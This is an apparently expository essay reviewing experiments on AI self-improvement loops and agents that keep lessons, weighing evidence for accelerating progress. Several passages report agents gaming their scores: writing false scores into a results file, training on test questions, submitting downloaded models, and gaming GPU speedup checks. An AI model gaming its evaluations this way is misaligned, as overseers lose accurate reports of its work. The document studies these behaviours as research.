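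Counting lost lessons would have the same problem as counting brain updates. Suppose 1,000 copies of the invoice agent each learn 20 things in a day. If 95% of these 20,000 lessons duplicate one another or something the model already knew, 1,000 remain. If half of those are wrong, 500 remain, and if only one in ten of the rest helps with any invoice other than the one that prompted it, 50 are useful. The next day's lessons may mostly repeat these 50.

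A better measure is how much the lessons would improve later work. The company could give copies of the agent the lessons from 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 earlier sessions, then test them all on next month's invoices with the same computing budget. It would also need a copy that spends the extra computing power on checking its own work, in case that helps just as much. If scores stop rising after ten sessions' worth of lessons, the agents were losing little of value. If scores are still rising at 1,000, the loss is large.

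A flat curve could also mean that the agent is bad at using notes. The company could check this by training the same lessons into the weights of another copy and testing it on the same invoices. It could look for something more like culture by starting each session from the lessons of the previous ones and seeing whether later sessions discover things that a fresh agent can't. Better performance alone wouldn't show this, because fifty saved facts about suppliers could make an invoice agent much better without leading to further discoveries.

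### Steps that can happen only once

The philosopher Magnus Vinding accepts that humans differ enormously from chimpanzees but doesn't expect AI to make a similar leap beyond humans. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* describes symbolic language and cumulative technology as changes from zero to one. People can build more power stations and larger libraries, but nobody can again be the first to store knowledge outside a brain. Similarly, chimpanzees have no physics at all, but people can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so even a far more intelligent system could only refine those predictions.

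Vinding also places the leap much later than the usual analogy does. Early humans probably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but there was no mathematics to learn. Most of the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans therefore arose after early humans appeared, through thousands of years of culture and technology. This weakens the idea that one change to one AI system would quickly have comparable effects.

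The range of human ability may be wide too. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict results, a beginner starts at about 300, while Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882. Vinding cites an estimate of about 3,600 for the best possible player. Computers could beat novices in the 1950s but took more than four decades to beat the world champion, in 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. AlphaZero used another method and covered the same distance much faster, in a single training run. Chess also has a perfect test of success, since the rules determine who won, so it offers little guidance on how long AI will take to develop an ability such as on-the-job learning.

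Humanity can't begin cumulative culture again, but a population of AI agents that lose everything they learn at the end of each session could begin to accumulate knowledge for the first time. This could transform what an agent learns in six months while adding much less to what the world as a whole knows, because people, companies and AI developers already accumulate knowledge.

AI Impacts uses "starting high" to describe a technology whose first version already scores well on some measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had built an albatross-sized one before it. But AI Impacts knows of no important measure on which a technology started high. If a new ability mattered a great deal, some broader measure that people already tracked, such as the profit a company makes from its resources, should jump too.

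### How often technologies jump

Because people disagree about what the human case shows, some look at technology in general. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports the results of AI Impacts' search through 37 technological trends for single advances worth many years of earlier progress. Ten events clearly produced more progress on some measure than another century of the old trend would have. Five more were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years, and the evidence for a further 48 was weaker. Fifteen clear cases is more than the five or so the group had verified earlier, but still few for such a wide search.

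AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* mostly covers trends chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, so a typical technology should have fewer. The number of jumps also depends on how each trend is extended. If the normal trend is linear or exponential, the tonnage of the British navy's largest battleships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876, each time by ten to a hundred years' worth of progress. Those jumps disappear if the trend follows a suitable curve that steepens faster than an exponential. The same ambiguity affects AI, because a forecaster who assumes steady growth will see a jump where one who assumes accelerating growth sees the trend continuing.

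*A prior for technological discontinuities* found a much higher rate of big jumps, with plausible ones in 32% of a sample of 50 technologies. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study pointed out that many of the entries were broad categories containing many technologies, such as robotics. A category counted if any technology in it had one jump.

The two findings are compatible. If a technology goes through 100 advances and each has a 0.4% chance of being a big jump, the chance of at least one is about 33%. So about a third of technologies could have a big jump at some point, even though almost none of the individual advances are big jumps. For an improvement loop, a sudden gain at some point over years of work is plausible, but there is little reason to expect one from the next change.

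AI Impacts didn't count the first step up from zero as a jump, because every measure that starts at zero has one. For example, the number of Xootr scooters went from none to one on the first day of production, which would be infinitely many years of progress by the group's method. The low rate of jumps therefore applies to abilities that AI systems already have in a weak form. It can't show how good the first system with a wholly new ability will be.

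Ngo had a separate doubt about applying the rate to AI. People design the parts of most technologies, but in machine learning a training process sets the weights, and the main input to that process, computing power, has been growing exponentially. Ngo suggested looking at fields that depend directly on a resource whose price is falling quickly, such as DNA sequencing. AI Impacts' general rate is still a reasonable place to start until someone collects those cases.

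### When a historical case transfers

A historical change is good evidence about AI only if whatever caused it is also at work in AI. The human jump came from people keeping and building on what others had learned. That makes it most relevant to agents that pass lessons to one another, and much less relevant to an improvement loop that adjusts the settings of a training run. Even for agents, the comparison depends on whether they gain from keeping more lessons, as Pope's account would suggest, or first need to find something like language, in which case a larger memory might not help.

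The comparison also holds only if selection favored similar things in both cases. Culture could improve quickly in human ancestors because evolution had hardly selected for it before. Applying this to on-the-job learning in AI would require checking how long the tests companies use to accept or reject model changes have rewarded lasting learning. If they have done so for years, developers have probably found the easy improvements already.

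Finally, there has to be a comparable reserve of knowledge to draw on. Apes lost nearly everything each individual had learned, so they had a lot to gain from keeping even a little. The Polar Inuit got their kayaks back after forty years because people on Baffin Island still knew how to make them. For an AI system learning the accounts department's work, the reserve is what the clerks already know and could show it. Skills that nobody has yet worked out have no such reserve.

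## Controlled tests of loops that rewrite code and training recipes

Researchers can run controlled experiments on an improvement loop, which they can't do with human history. They can give a random search the same budget to see whether the loop relies on more than luck and many trials. They can also test the finished system on held-out tasks, and check whether later rounds bring gains faster than earlier ones on the same budget, which would be a sign of recursive improvement. Few studies do all three checks.

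### Autoresearch

The clearest example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It works on nanochat, Karpathy's code for training a small language model comparable to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Schmid explains in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that a coding agent may edit only one file, which contains the model's design and training settings. It may not change the code that prepares the data or computes the score. Each trial trains a model for about five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The program keeps a change if it improves the score and discards it otherwise. The agent reads the record of past trials before it chooses the next one.

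Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it found 20 improvements in about 700 trials, or about one in every 35. Fortune (2026) reports that the same 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The time needed to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, so each change reduced it by roughly 0.6% on average. One change added a multiplier that Karpathy had overlooked in the step where the model calculates how relevant words are to each other.

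The loop searched for changes on a 12-layer network, and *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that they also worked on a 24-layer one. This is a real held-out result, because changes that help a small model often fail on a larger one. However, it only shows transfer to a similar network, since the larger one used the same code and basic design.

A second round cut the time by about 8%, to 1.65 hours. This was a smaller saving than in the first round, even though Karpathy had pointed the agent to a good source of ideas, a related public project. Some of the new gains came from changes to the network's architecture. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of acceleration.

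### Random search and ordinary tuning software

Software tuned training settings automatically long before language models could write code. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared several such tuners with language-model agents on nanochat. They took 14 settings from Karpathy's file, such as the number of layers and the learning rates, and chose a range for each. Some agents could change only these settings, while others could rewrite the whole file. Each method ran three times, with 24 hours of training time on one GPU per run.

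| Method | What it could change | Best score (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | nothing | about 0.991 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | whole file | 0.9814 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | whole file | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard tuner | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur, a tuner combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

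The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 improved the score nearly four times as much as random search did. It roughly tied with TPE, since their scores differed by 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between repeated runs of either method. The weaker agent did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 settings. Ferreira and colleagues left out the cost of running the language models, so the agents would look somewhat worse at equal total cost.

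Much of the difference came from avoiding crashes. Random search ran out of memory in 56% of trials, compared with 11% for TPE and 5% for the Opus agent. But a tuner can only adjust the settings it receives, so it could not have added the multiplier that Karpathy's code lacked. Centaur's result suggests that the two approaches draw on different information. Its tuner tracks which settings have worked, and its language model may override the tuner's proposal in 30% of trials.

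Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, ran a similar comparison ten times per model, with about four hours for each run. GPT-5.5 and the small, fast GPT-5.3-codex-spark beat random search, but GPT-5.3-codex did worse than random search in the same loop. Autoresearch therefore beats random search only with some models, and a loop that stalls with one model may work with the next.

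### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Autoresearch builds on a single best version. Two systems from 2025 instead keep many candidates, so a version that looks mediocre at first can still lead to a good one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has language models alter programs, scores each program automatically and builds on the best. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes two of its results. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. It also achieved a 23% speedup in a piece of code that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The second result is a small step towards recursion, because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models. But that code is only one part of training, so training as a whole sped up by much less.

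These results don't show how much the evolutionary search contributed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods did about as well as elaborate code-evolution systems in several domains. It also warns that the search's apparent success can come from knowledge people put into the setup. A well-stated problem and a good starting program already rule out most of the bad answers.

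The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same approach to agents that rewrite their own code. The older, theoretical Gödel machine changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin version tests each new agent on programming tasks. It relies on the assumption that an agent better at programming is also better at reprogramming itself.

Its successors have mostly changed how the loop chooses among agents. The Huxley–Gödel Machine selects agents whose descendants perform well, even if their own scores are modest. In Hyperagents, the loop can also rewrite the code that proposes new agents. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists several more successors, including a Mendel Gödel Machine that evolves agents by comparing them.

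A newer system, ELITE, does not use task scores while it runs. Several copies of an agent each try a different change, and a model then reads the resulting code and merges the parts that fit together. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of the field, reports that this raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming work in real software, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took about nine times as long, and the Huxley–Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took about three times as long. ELITE's gain is hard to explain as overfitting to the test, because the test results never influenced its choices. On this benchmark, selection by score added at most about three points to what a model could achieve by judging the code's design.

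### Eight days of AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that the company Weco AI built for improving an AI research agent. An inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent sees only public scores for its work. The outer loop keeps a rewrite if the new agent does better on private scores with the same budget per task. Using private scores makes it harder to fit the test, and keeping the budget equal means that an agent can't win by using more computing power.

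The loop ran unattended for eight days and tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, between steps 2 and 85, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over about two years, scored 0.749.

The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose all 100 agents, including the first, were equally good, and their grades differed only by luck. The second agent would have a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted rewrites is then

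1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs of AIDE² had two and four acceptances. Seven in one run is more than luck would usually produce, and the later acceptances in that run are harder to attribute to chance than the early ones, but the count alone can't rule out luck.

The held-out results are more convincing. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on three collections of programming and machine-learning problems, and on a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the loop. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. On the weather task, the improved agents found the same kind of solution in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the human-built one each found something comparable at most once. However, the agent from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, so the second half of the run didn't bring a general improvement.

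Some of the accepted changes are easy to understand. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and reread its full history at every step. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, regularly changed which one it applied to its best solution, and read a short summary instead of the full history. Its prompts were 7 to about 50 times shorter, so the same money paid for more attempts. Other changes did nothing. For example, a rule against picking lucky high scores never altered a choice when the researchers replayed it. The agent also patched a scoring script that failed an entire task if any test case crashed. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research.

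"Eight days against two years" also leaves out some of the human work. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of one that people had designed, and the outer agent that wrote the rewrites was Weco's production agent, running on a stronger model than the inner one. The loop therefore relied on the two years of human work. Weco's engineers also had to build something that worked with an existing product, a constraint the loop didn't have. Srikanth and colleagues mainly compared the loop's agent with the human-built one, so their results don't show how many of the seven improvements an unguided search would have found for the same money.

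### A better scaffold or another attempt

AIDE² fixed the budget because a loop can easily produce a scaffold that does better only because it works longer. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) tries to separate the sources of such gains, and in many settings it traces a large share to overfitting or extra computing power. In one comparison, all five systems reached 100% on the tasks they had searched on, and the paper attributes 98% of that gain to overfitting. In four settings, the evolved scaffold did worse on test tasks than the original. On SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, the improvement was clearer and carried over.

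*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold evolution with simply letting the agent try each task several times on the same budget. The study used 89 command-line tasks and averaged the results of three models. With no tests to check its answers, the original agent solved 68.2% of the tasks on the first try, and 72.3% when it made five attempts and chose the one it judged best. Evolving the scaffold for five rounds gave 67.4%, slightly below the original agent's first-try result.

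When the methods could use each task's tests, repeated attempts solved 82.0% of tasks. The evolved scaffold solved 69.7% on a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. Comparing the loop with repeated attempts somewhat understates its value, because repeated attempts need a reliable test and extra computing power for every future task, whereas a scaffold only has to be improved once. But the lasting benefit was only about two percentage points, measured on the same tasks the loop had used in its search, and Wang and colleagues found that the evolved scaffolds carried over poorly to other tasks.

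The loop did much better on long games. Rewriting the scaffold beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, and by 11% on another set. Games give detailed feedback throughout, and a scaffold can add more when the rules are unfamiliar. But in these tests the loop adapted the scaffold to a particular game, so the result doesn't show that the scaffold would help in a new one.

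Learning a job over months resembles the games in being long and full of unwritten rules. It lacks their frequent and accurate scores.

### What checking costs

An improvement loop uses compute on every version it tests, including the ones it discards. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this compute in tokens. They gave six methods the same sequences of 105 programming tasks and 89 command-line tasks, and repeated the experiment with two language models. They scored each method on a task before it could learn from that task, so every score came from a task that was new to the agent.

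Three of the methods (Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI) propose changes to an agent's scaffold or skills and test them on earlier tasks. Testing accounted for 74.8% of the tokens Meta-Harness used for improvement, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. In every setting, these methods used more tokens to improve the agent than to do the tasks. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest versions it had already saved, compared with 182 million to do the 89 tasks. Between about a quarter and a half of the tokens used for improvement went to versions that were never used on a later task.

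A much simpler method did at least as well. Every four tasks, the agent revised a single short note based on its failures, without testing whether the new note was better. This method solved an average of 59.2% of the tasks across the four settings, compared with 57.1% for Meta-Harness, 55.4% for EvoSkill, 55.0% for RRSI and 54.5% for an agent that never changed. It used about two-thirds fewer tokens than the three methods that tested their changes. Some of the differences in accuracy are as small as one task out of 89, but the difference in token use is large and consistent.

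The results for RRSI are a reason to be cautious about relying on a system's first report. According to Huxiu, its developers found gains of up to 6.0 points on the tasks it had optimised for and up to 4.3 points on others. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it beat the unchanged agent by about one point in two settings and by 4.5 points in a third, but did 4.5 points worse in the fourth.

The short task sequences put methods that use many tokens for improvement at a disadvantage. With one model on the command-line tasks, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, and its scaffold then used 30 million fewer tokens than the note-keeping agent over the 89 tasks. If the loop had stopped there and the scaffold had kept using fewer tokens at the same rate, the reduction would have offset the tokens used on improvement after about 1,700 tasks. A large company could run that many tasks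 in a day, but a loop that has to start again for each new job or customer might never reach that number.

Checking also becomes more expensive as the improvements get smaller. Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time and a change raises its success rate by d. For that gain to be twice the size of the expected random error, each version needs about

n = 2 / d²

attempts. This gives 200 attempts for a gain of ten percentage points, 5,000 for two points and 20,000 for one. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but halving the gain still quadruples the amount of testing. A loop that finds the large improvements first will therefore pay more and more to recognise the rest. Autoresearch suffers less from this problem, because its score averages over a large amount of text instead of counting successes and failures.

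### Training a model in ten hours

Autoresearch starts from a training recipe that already works. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can create one. Each agent received a raw language model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. A raw model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. The agent had to find or create training data, write the training code and submit a better model. The experiment used four small models and seven tests, ranging from school arithmetic to medical advice.

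In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train a model that started at 0% on a programming test. Its first training run used 203,000 examples and was less than halfway through when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%, then made two passes over 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%, with under an hour left. Each trial took so long that only two rounds of the loop fitted into the ten hours.

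The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score across all the tests from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions trained by the models' developers for general use scored 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap. Some of that gain was only a matter of format, since the raw models reached 18.1% without any training when their instructions included a few worked examples. Measured from that score, the agent closed 15% of the gap.

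Results varied widely between tests. On a test of calling software functions correctly, agents raised the average score from 1.5% to as much as 75.9%, and one agent trained a Google model to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Agents made hardly any progress on competition mathematics and creative writing. Function calling has a strict format and answers that are easy to check, and the agent could spend all ten hours on it, whereas Google was training a model for many uses.

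Rank and colleagues scored the finished models on test questions that the agents were forbidden to train on, so the gains are real, apart from any cheating that escaped detection. They did not compare the agents with random search, and each run was too short to show whether improvement speeds up. Scores rose quickly from one AI model to the next, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 two months later, but that increase came from Anthropic training new models, not from the loop in the experiment.

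Later systems have done better on the benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that gave the agent more structure, such as a shared store of useful data or fixed steps for planning, training and evaluation. People designed these structures, which suggests that the agents of early 2026 were limited by how they organized their work as well as by a lack of time.

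### Strong checkers, weak checkers and gaming the score

Chen, Wang and Qu's survey ranks checkers, with proof checkers near the top and models that judge their own work near the bottom, and found stronger self-improvement with those near the top. One reason is that fewer wrong answers get through to retraining. A sound proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, while a model that shares the mistakes of the system it judges may accept most of that system's wrong answers.

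The pattern across papers could also arise because developers have trained models hardest on proofs and programs, which are the easiest things to check. Loops might therefore do well there even with a mediocre checker. The experiment by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem by using the same tasks with different checkers. When the agent judged its own work, repeated attempts added 4 points and scaffold evolution lowered the score by about 1. With real tests, repeated attempts added 14 points and scaffold evolution added 2. ELITE is an exception to the pattern, gaining 25 points with little more than a check that the code ran. A model that can already write good agent code may need a checker less than one that has to find it by trial and error.

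A checker can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The survey distinguishes checking an answer from first choosing what is worth testing, and no checker in the ranking helps with that choice.

Saponati tested what agents do when the scoring code breaks. In one experiment, it returned the same number whatever the agent did. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-codex often noticed the fault and tried to fix it, but both ended up writing a better (lower) score into the results. The loop accepted each false score as progress and prompted the agent for a lower one, until GPT-5.5 reported minus infinity. The agents couldn't edit the scoring code, but they could edit the file that recorded the score. Protecting the scoring code is therefore not enough if the agent controls how the score reaches the loop.

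In another experiment, the score was a fixed number plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. No agent cheated, but none realised that the score was meaningless. Over about 50 trials, roughly what fitted into one run, luck alone would produce an apparent improvement of around 0.045, three times what the best pure agent achieved on nanochat in a whole day.

Agents also cheat when the checker works. In PostTrainBench, some trained their models on the test questions, and others submitted a finished model from the internet instead of training their own. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect such cases and gave those runs the raw model's score.

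Improvement loops don't always make gaming worse. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up small pieces of GPU code, then checked whether the gains survived when the code ran inside a real training program. The starting agent gamed the score in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32%, and the human-built agent in 39%. The loop had never directly rewarded agents for gaming less, although it had chosen them by scores they couldn't see. The test had only 38 cases, so the difference between the final agent and the human-built one is just three cases.

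### Whether the improver improves

In the main run of AIDE², the same outer agent did all the editing. Each accepted rewrite became the code to edit in the next round, but it never replaced the outer agent. By the definition used here, the run was an ordinary improvement loop that produced a research agent.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate swap test. They started six new runs of 50 steps from the agent that the loop had produced by step 47. That agent also did the rewriting in three runs, and Weco's human-built agent did it in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, which might mean it searches faster. With three runs on each side, the researchers call the result inconclusive, but it does show that the self-improved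 agent could do the job without an obvious loss of quality.

All of these runs ended near the original run's 0.778. This may be a coincidence, but it could also happen if the tasks and the underlying model left little room for a scaffold to raise the score further. In that case, even a much better improver would have had trouble scoring much higher.

*Organon* (2026) describes a system that revises itself while it searches for scientific and programming solutions. It reports seven runs in which the original agent never beat the starting program, so all progress came after the agent had changed itself. This is suggestive, but the original agent typically had only four attempts before the first revision, and never more than eight. Without a comparison in which it carried on unchanged, it is unclear whether it would have succeeded with a few more attempts. Some of the early failures were also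 basic, such as not knowing the required answer format, and fixing a mistake like that gives a large one-time gain.

Hyperagents goes further, because it can rewrite the code that produces new agents. Schmid reports that some of its improvements, such as better storage of memories, helped in later runs and on other tasks. A system can therefore improve its own method of improvement on a small scale, but nobody has shown that such gains continue. A second survey, by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that research agents don't yet turn progress on research tasks into lasting gains in research ability.

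Such a result is missing partly because swap tests are expensive. Researchers have to repeat the whole loop many times with each improver, then test every finished agent on held-out tasks. Srikanth and colleagues judged this too expensive for a system whose single main run took eight days.

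## Controlled tests of systems that pass on what they learn

An agent that finishes a task can keep what it learned as notes, as changes to its model's weights, or as solutions it shares with other agents. Its score may then rise for several reasons. Suppose the invoice agent does better after a month at work. It may have noted that a supplier bills in Swiss francs, which is recall. It may now always run a currency check it used to skip half the time, which is better use of an existing skill. Or it may detect a kind of fraud it could never detect before, which is a new skill.

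Two comparisons help separate these explanations. If the original agent sometimes detects the fraud in a hundred attempts, it already had the skill, and the month of learning only made it more reliable. If a fresh agent does as well after reading a page of facts about the company, the improvement came mostly from remembering facts. Most of the studies below made neither comparison, so their gains often have more than one possible explanation.

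### From a finished task to a stored lesson

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) divided note-keeping into three jobs, all done by the same language model. In their system, ACE, a Generator attempts the task, a Reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what helped or went wrong, and a Curator turns these findings into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a file and removes near-duplicates. Each entry records how often it has helped or misled the agent.

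ACE protects old entries by adding new ones one at a time and using code to copy the old ones exactly. In an earlier system called Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrote the whole file at every step. At step 60 of one run, the file held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the file to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes at all. Repeated rewriting carries the same risk as a human transmission chain, in which imperfect copying eventually loses something important.

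EvoLib, a system from Microsoft, does more to generalise its lessons. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of library entry. A skill is a reusable piece of a solution, such as a function taken from a finished program. An insight is a reminder, such as to scale the features before running a logistic regression. When a new entry resembles an old one, the model tries to merge them into one that covers both. A Microsoft Research blog post, *EvoLib* (2026), explains that an agent that stores everything soon has trouble finding what is relevant.

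EvoLib also estimates how much each entry is worth. It attempts every task several times with different entries from the library, then compares the attempts:

value = ln(average score with the entry / average score without it)

If attempts with an entry average 0.6 and attempts without it average 0.5, the entry's value on that task is 0.18. If attempts with it average only 0.4, its value is −0.22. EvoLib averages these values over many tasks and uses the better entries more often. It has no access to the correct answers, so the model scores its own attempts. On a programming task, for example, the model writes tests and counts how many its program passes.

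### What the notes add

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other apps. The agent's average score on new tasks rose from 42.4 to 59.4 after it took notes on training tasks with known answers. Without those answers it still reached 57.2, because it could learn much of what it needed from error messages and failed commands. When it started with an empty file and took notes while working through the test tasks once, it reached 56.1.

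These gains probably come mostly from recall. The apps work the same way in every task, so a note about how one behaves stays useful. A new employee in an accounts department learns similar things in the first month, so the gains matter even if the agent reasons no better than before.

On two financial tests, ACE's results depended on the feedback the agent got. FiNER requires choosing one of 139 labels for items in company reports. The agent's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when it learned the correct answer after each item, but fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it didn't. On Formula, which involves calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the answers. A calculation probably gives the model more to check than a choice of label does.

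EvoLib's tests show how much of a gain can come from extra attempts. All the methods in this table except the single attempt had the same token budget.

| Test | Single attempt | Best of several attempts | EvoLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 57.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| BigCodeBench Hard (programming) | 29.7 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| LiveCodeBench Hard (programming) | 58.8 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

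In mathematics, trying several times and choosing the most promising answer gave 84% of EvoLib's gain. On LiveCodeBench, another method without a library, which repeatedly combines a model's attempts into better ones, also reached 70.0. Most of the improvement on these tests therefore came from better use of skills the models already had. Sharing lessons across problems did help, because EvoLib did worse when it kept a separate library for each problem. But EvoLib went through the same problems repeatedly, so these results don't show how it would do on new ones.

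Storing experience can also hurt performance. ExpRAG, a method that looks up records of past attempts, lowered success on planning puzzles from 62.8% to 39.4%.

### One attempt at each task

A job is more like a stream of new tasks than a fixed list that an agent can repeat. Xu and colleagues tested this setting with o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which attempted each task once and could use only what it had learned from earlier tasks. EvoLib raised success on the planning puzzles from 62.8% to 72.8%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it raised success from 53.3% to 57.4%. This was not significantly better than the 56.7% from ReasoningBank, another system that stores lessons from past successes and failures.

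Given one successful and one failed attempt of its own at a planning puzzle, the model would rate the successful one higher about 99% of the time, compared with 67% on BigCodeBench. EvoLib still improved results on BigCodeBench, so it can work with moderately noisy judgement. Xu and colleagues caution that the method assumes the model's judgement is more often useful than misleading.

Hu's Carnegie Mellon thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), found less benefit from ACE on Toolathlon, a harder stream of tasks that use many different tools and have less in common than AppWorld's. Agents that took notes did not consistently beat agents that didn't. This would make sense if ACE mainly helps agents remember how their surroundings work, since those surroundings keep changing in Toolathlon, but Hu's experiment did not identify the cause.

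The thesis also tested a small form of recursive improvement. Hu gave the note-writing part of ACE its own lasting memory so that it could learn across tasks how to write better notes. One version also practised on repeated tasks beforehand. Neither version reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld, and with a smaller model the added memory made the file much longer and the results worse. Similarly, people in the totem-pole game who inherited more tools were no faster at finding new ones.

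*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports more success with another approach, in which one part of the system revises the procedure for taking notes and another follows it. The system needed about a fifth as many attempts as ACE to reach a higher accuracy on its training tasks. This suggests that note-taking itself can improve, but training accuracy is weak evidence that the improved procedure helps with unfamiliar work.

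In most of these streams, unlike in a job, a mistake on one task doesn't create problems in the next. A clerk who pays the wrong supplier may spend a week sorting it out. The streams are also short, and the published tests of EvoLib and ACE used models well behind the best of late 2026. The strongest was GPT-5.1, and ACE still improved its results. Better models might gain more because they take better notes, or less because they already know much of what the notes contain.

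### When a correct answer counts as a failure

Hu then audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed, examining both the benchmark's internal workings and the agents' actions. All 74 tasks had benchmark problems. The audit also found agent errors in 35 of them, but no supported fault in the agent in the other 39. Because Hu chose tasks that agents often failed, the audit doesn't show how common such problems are in Toolathlon as a whole.

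An agent that learns from failure learns a false lesson from a faulty test. Suppose the invoice agent correctly approves an invoice from a supplier with two addresses, but the company's answer list mistakenly gives "send to a manager" as the correct answer. The Reflector receives the attempt marked as a failure and has to explain what the agent did wrong. It may well produce a rule that every invoice from a supplier with two addresses must go to a manager.

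A few such rules can cancel out a lot of learning. Suppose the agent is marked wrong on 20 of 200 invoices, but the answer list is wrong in 10 of those cases. The 10 real errors produce 10 good lessons, each of which prevents one error in the next 200 invoices. A single false rule that makes the agent mishandle one invoice in 20 would cause 10 new errors in that batch, as many as the good lessons prevent.

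Counting how often an entry helps won't remove the false rule if the company keeps using the same list, because the rule matches the list every time and its record looks excellent. Random grading errors tend to average out over many tasks, but a fixed error in the answers keeps confirming the same false rule. The agent ends up gaming the score unintentionally.

An employee might ask a colleague why the list conflicts with common sense. An agent could too, but it has no reason to if its loop treats every failure as its own fault. The audit also had access to the benchmark's internal workings, which an agent normally lacks. Finding the cause can be even harder in a real job, as it is for the canoe builder whose boat breaks up after five years.

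### A model that sets its own questions

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model's weights, using no existing questions or human answers. They made two copies of a base language model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes questions and earns a reward when they are difficult for the Solver. The Solver answers each question many times and is trained to treat its most common answer as correct. A model with 4 billion weights gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning.

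The most common answer is not always correct, and it became less reliable during training. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% in R-Zero. In VisPlay, a similar system for images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

Voting strengthens whichever answer a model already favours, right or wrong. With two possible answers, a majority vote among nine attempts is right 73% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. As the Challenger gets better at finding hard questions, voting makes the labels less accurate on more of them. Label accuracy therefore falls even if the Solver isn't losing ability, and by the end more than a third of the Solver's training labels are wrong.

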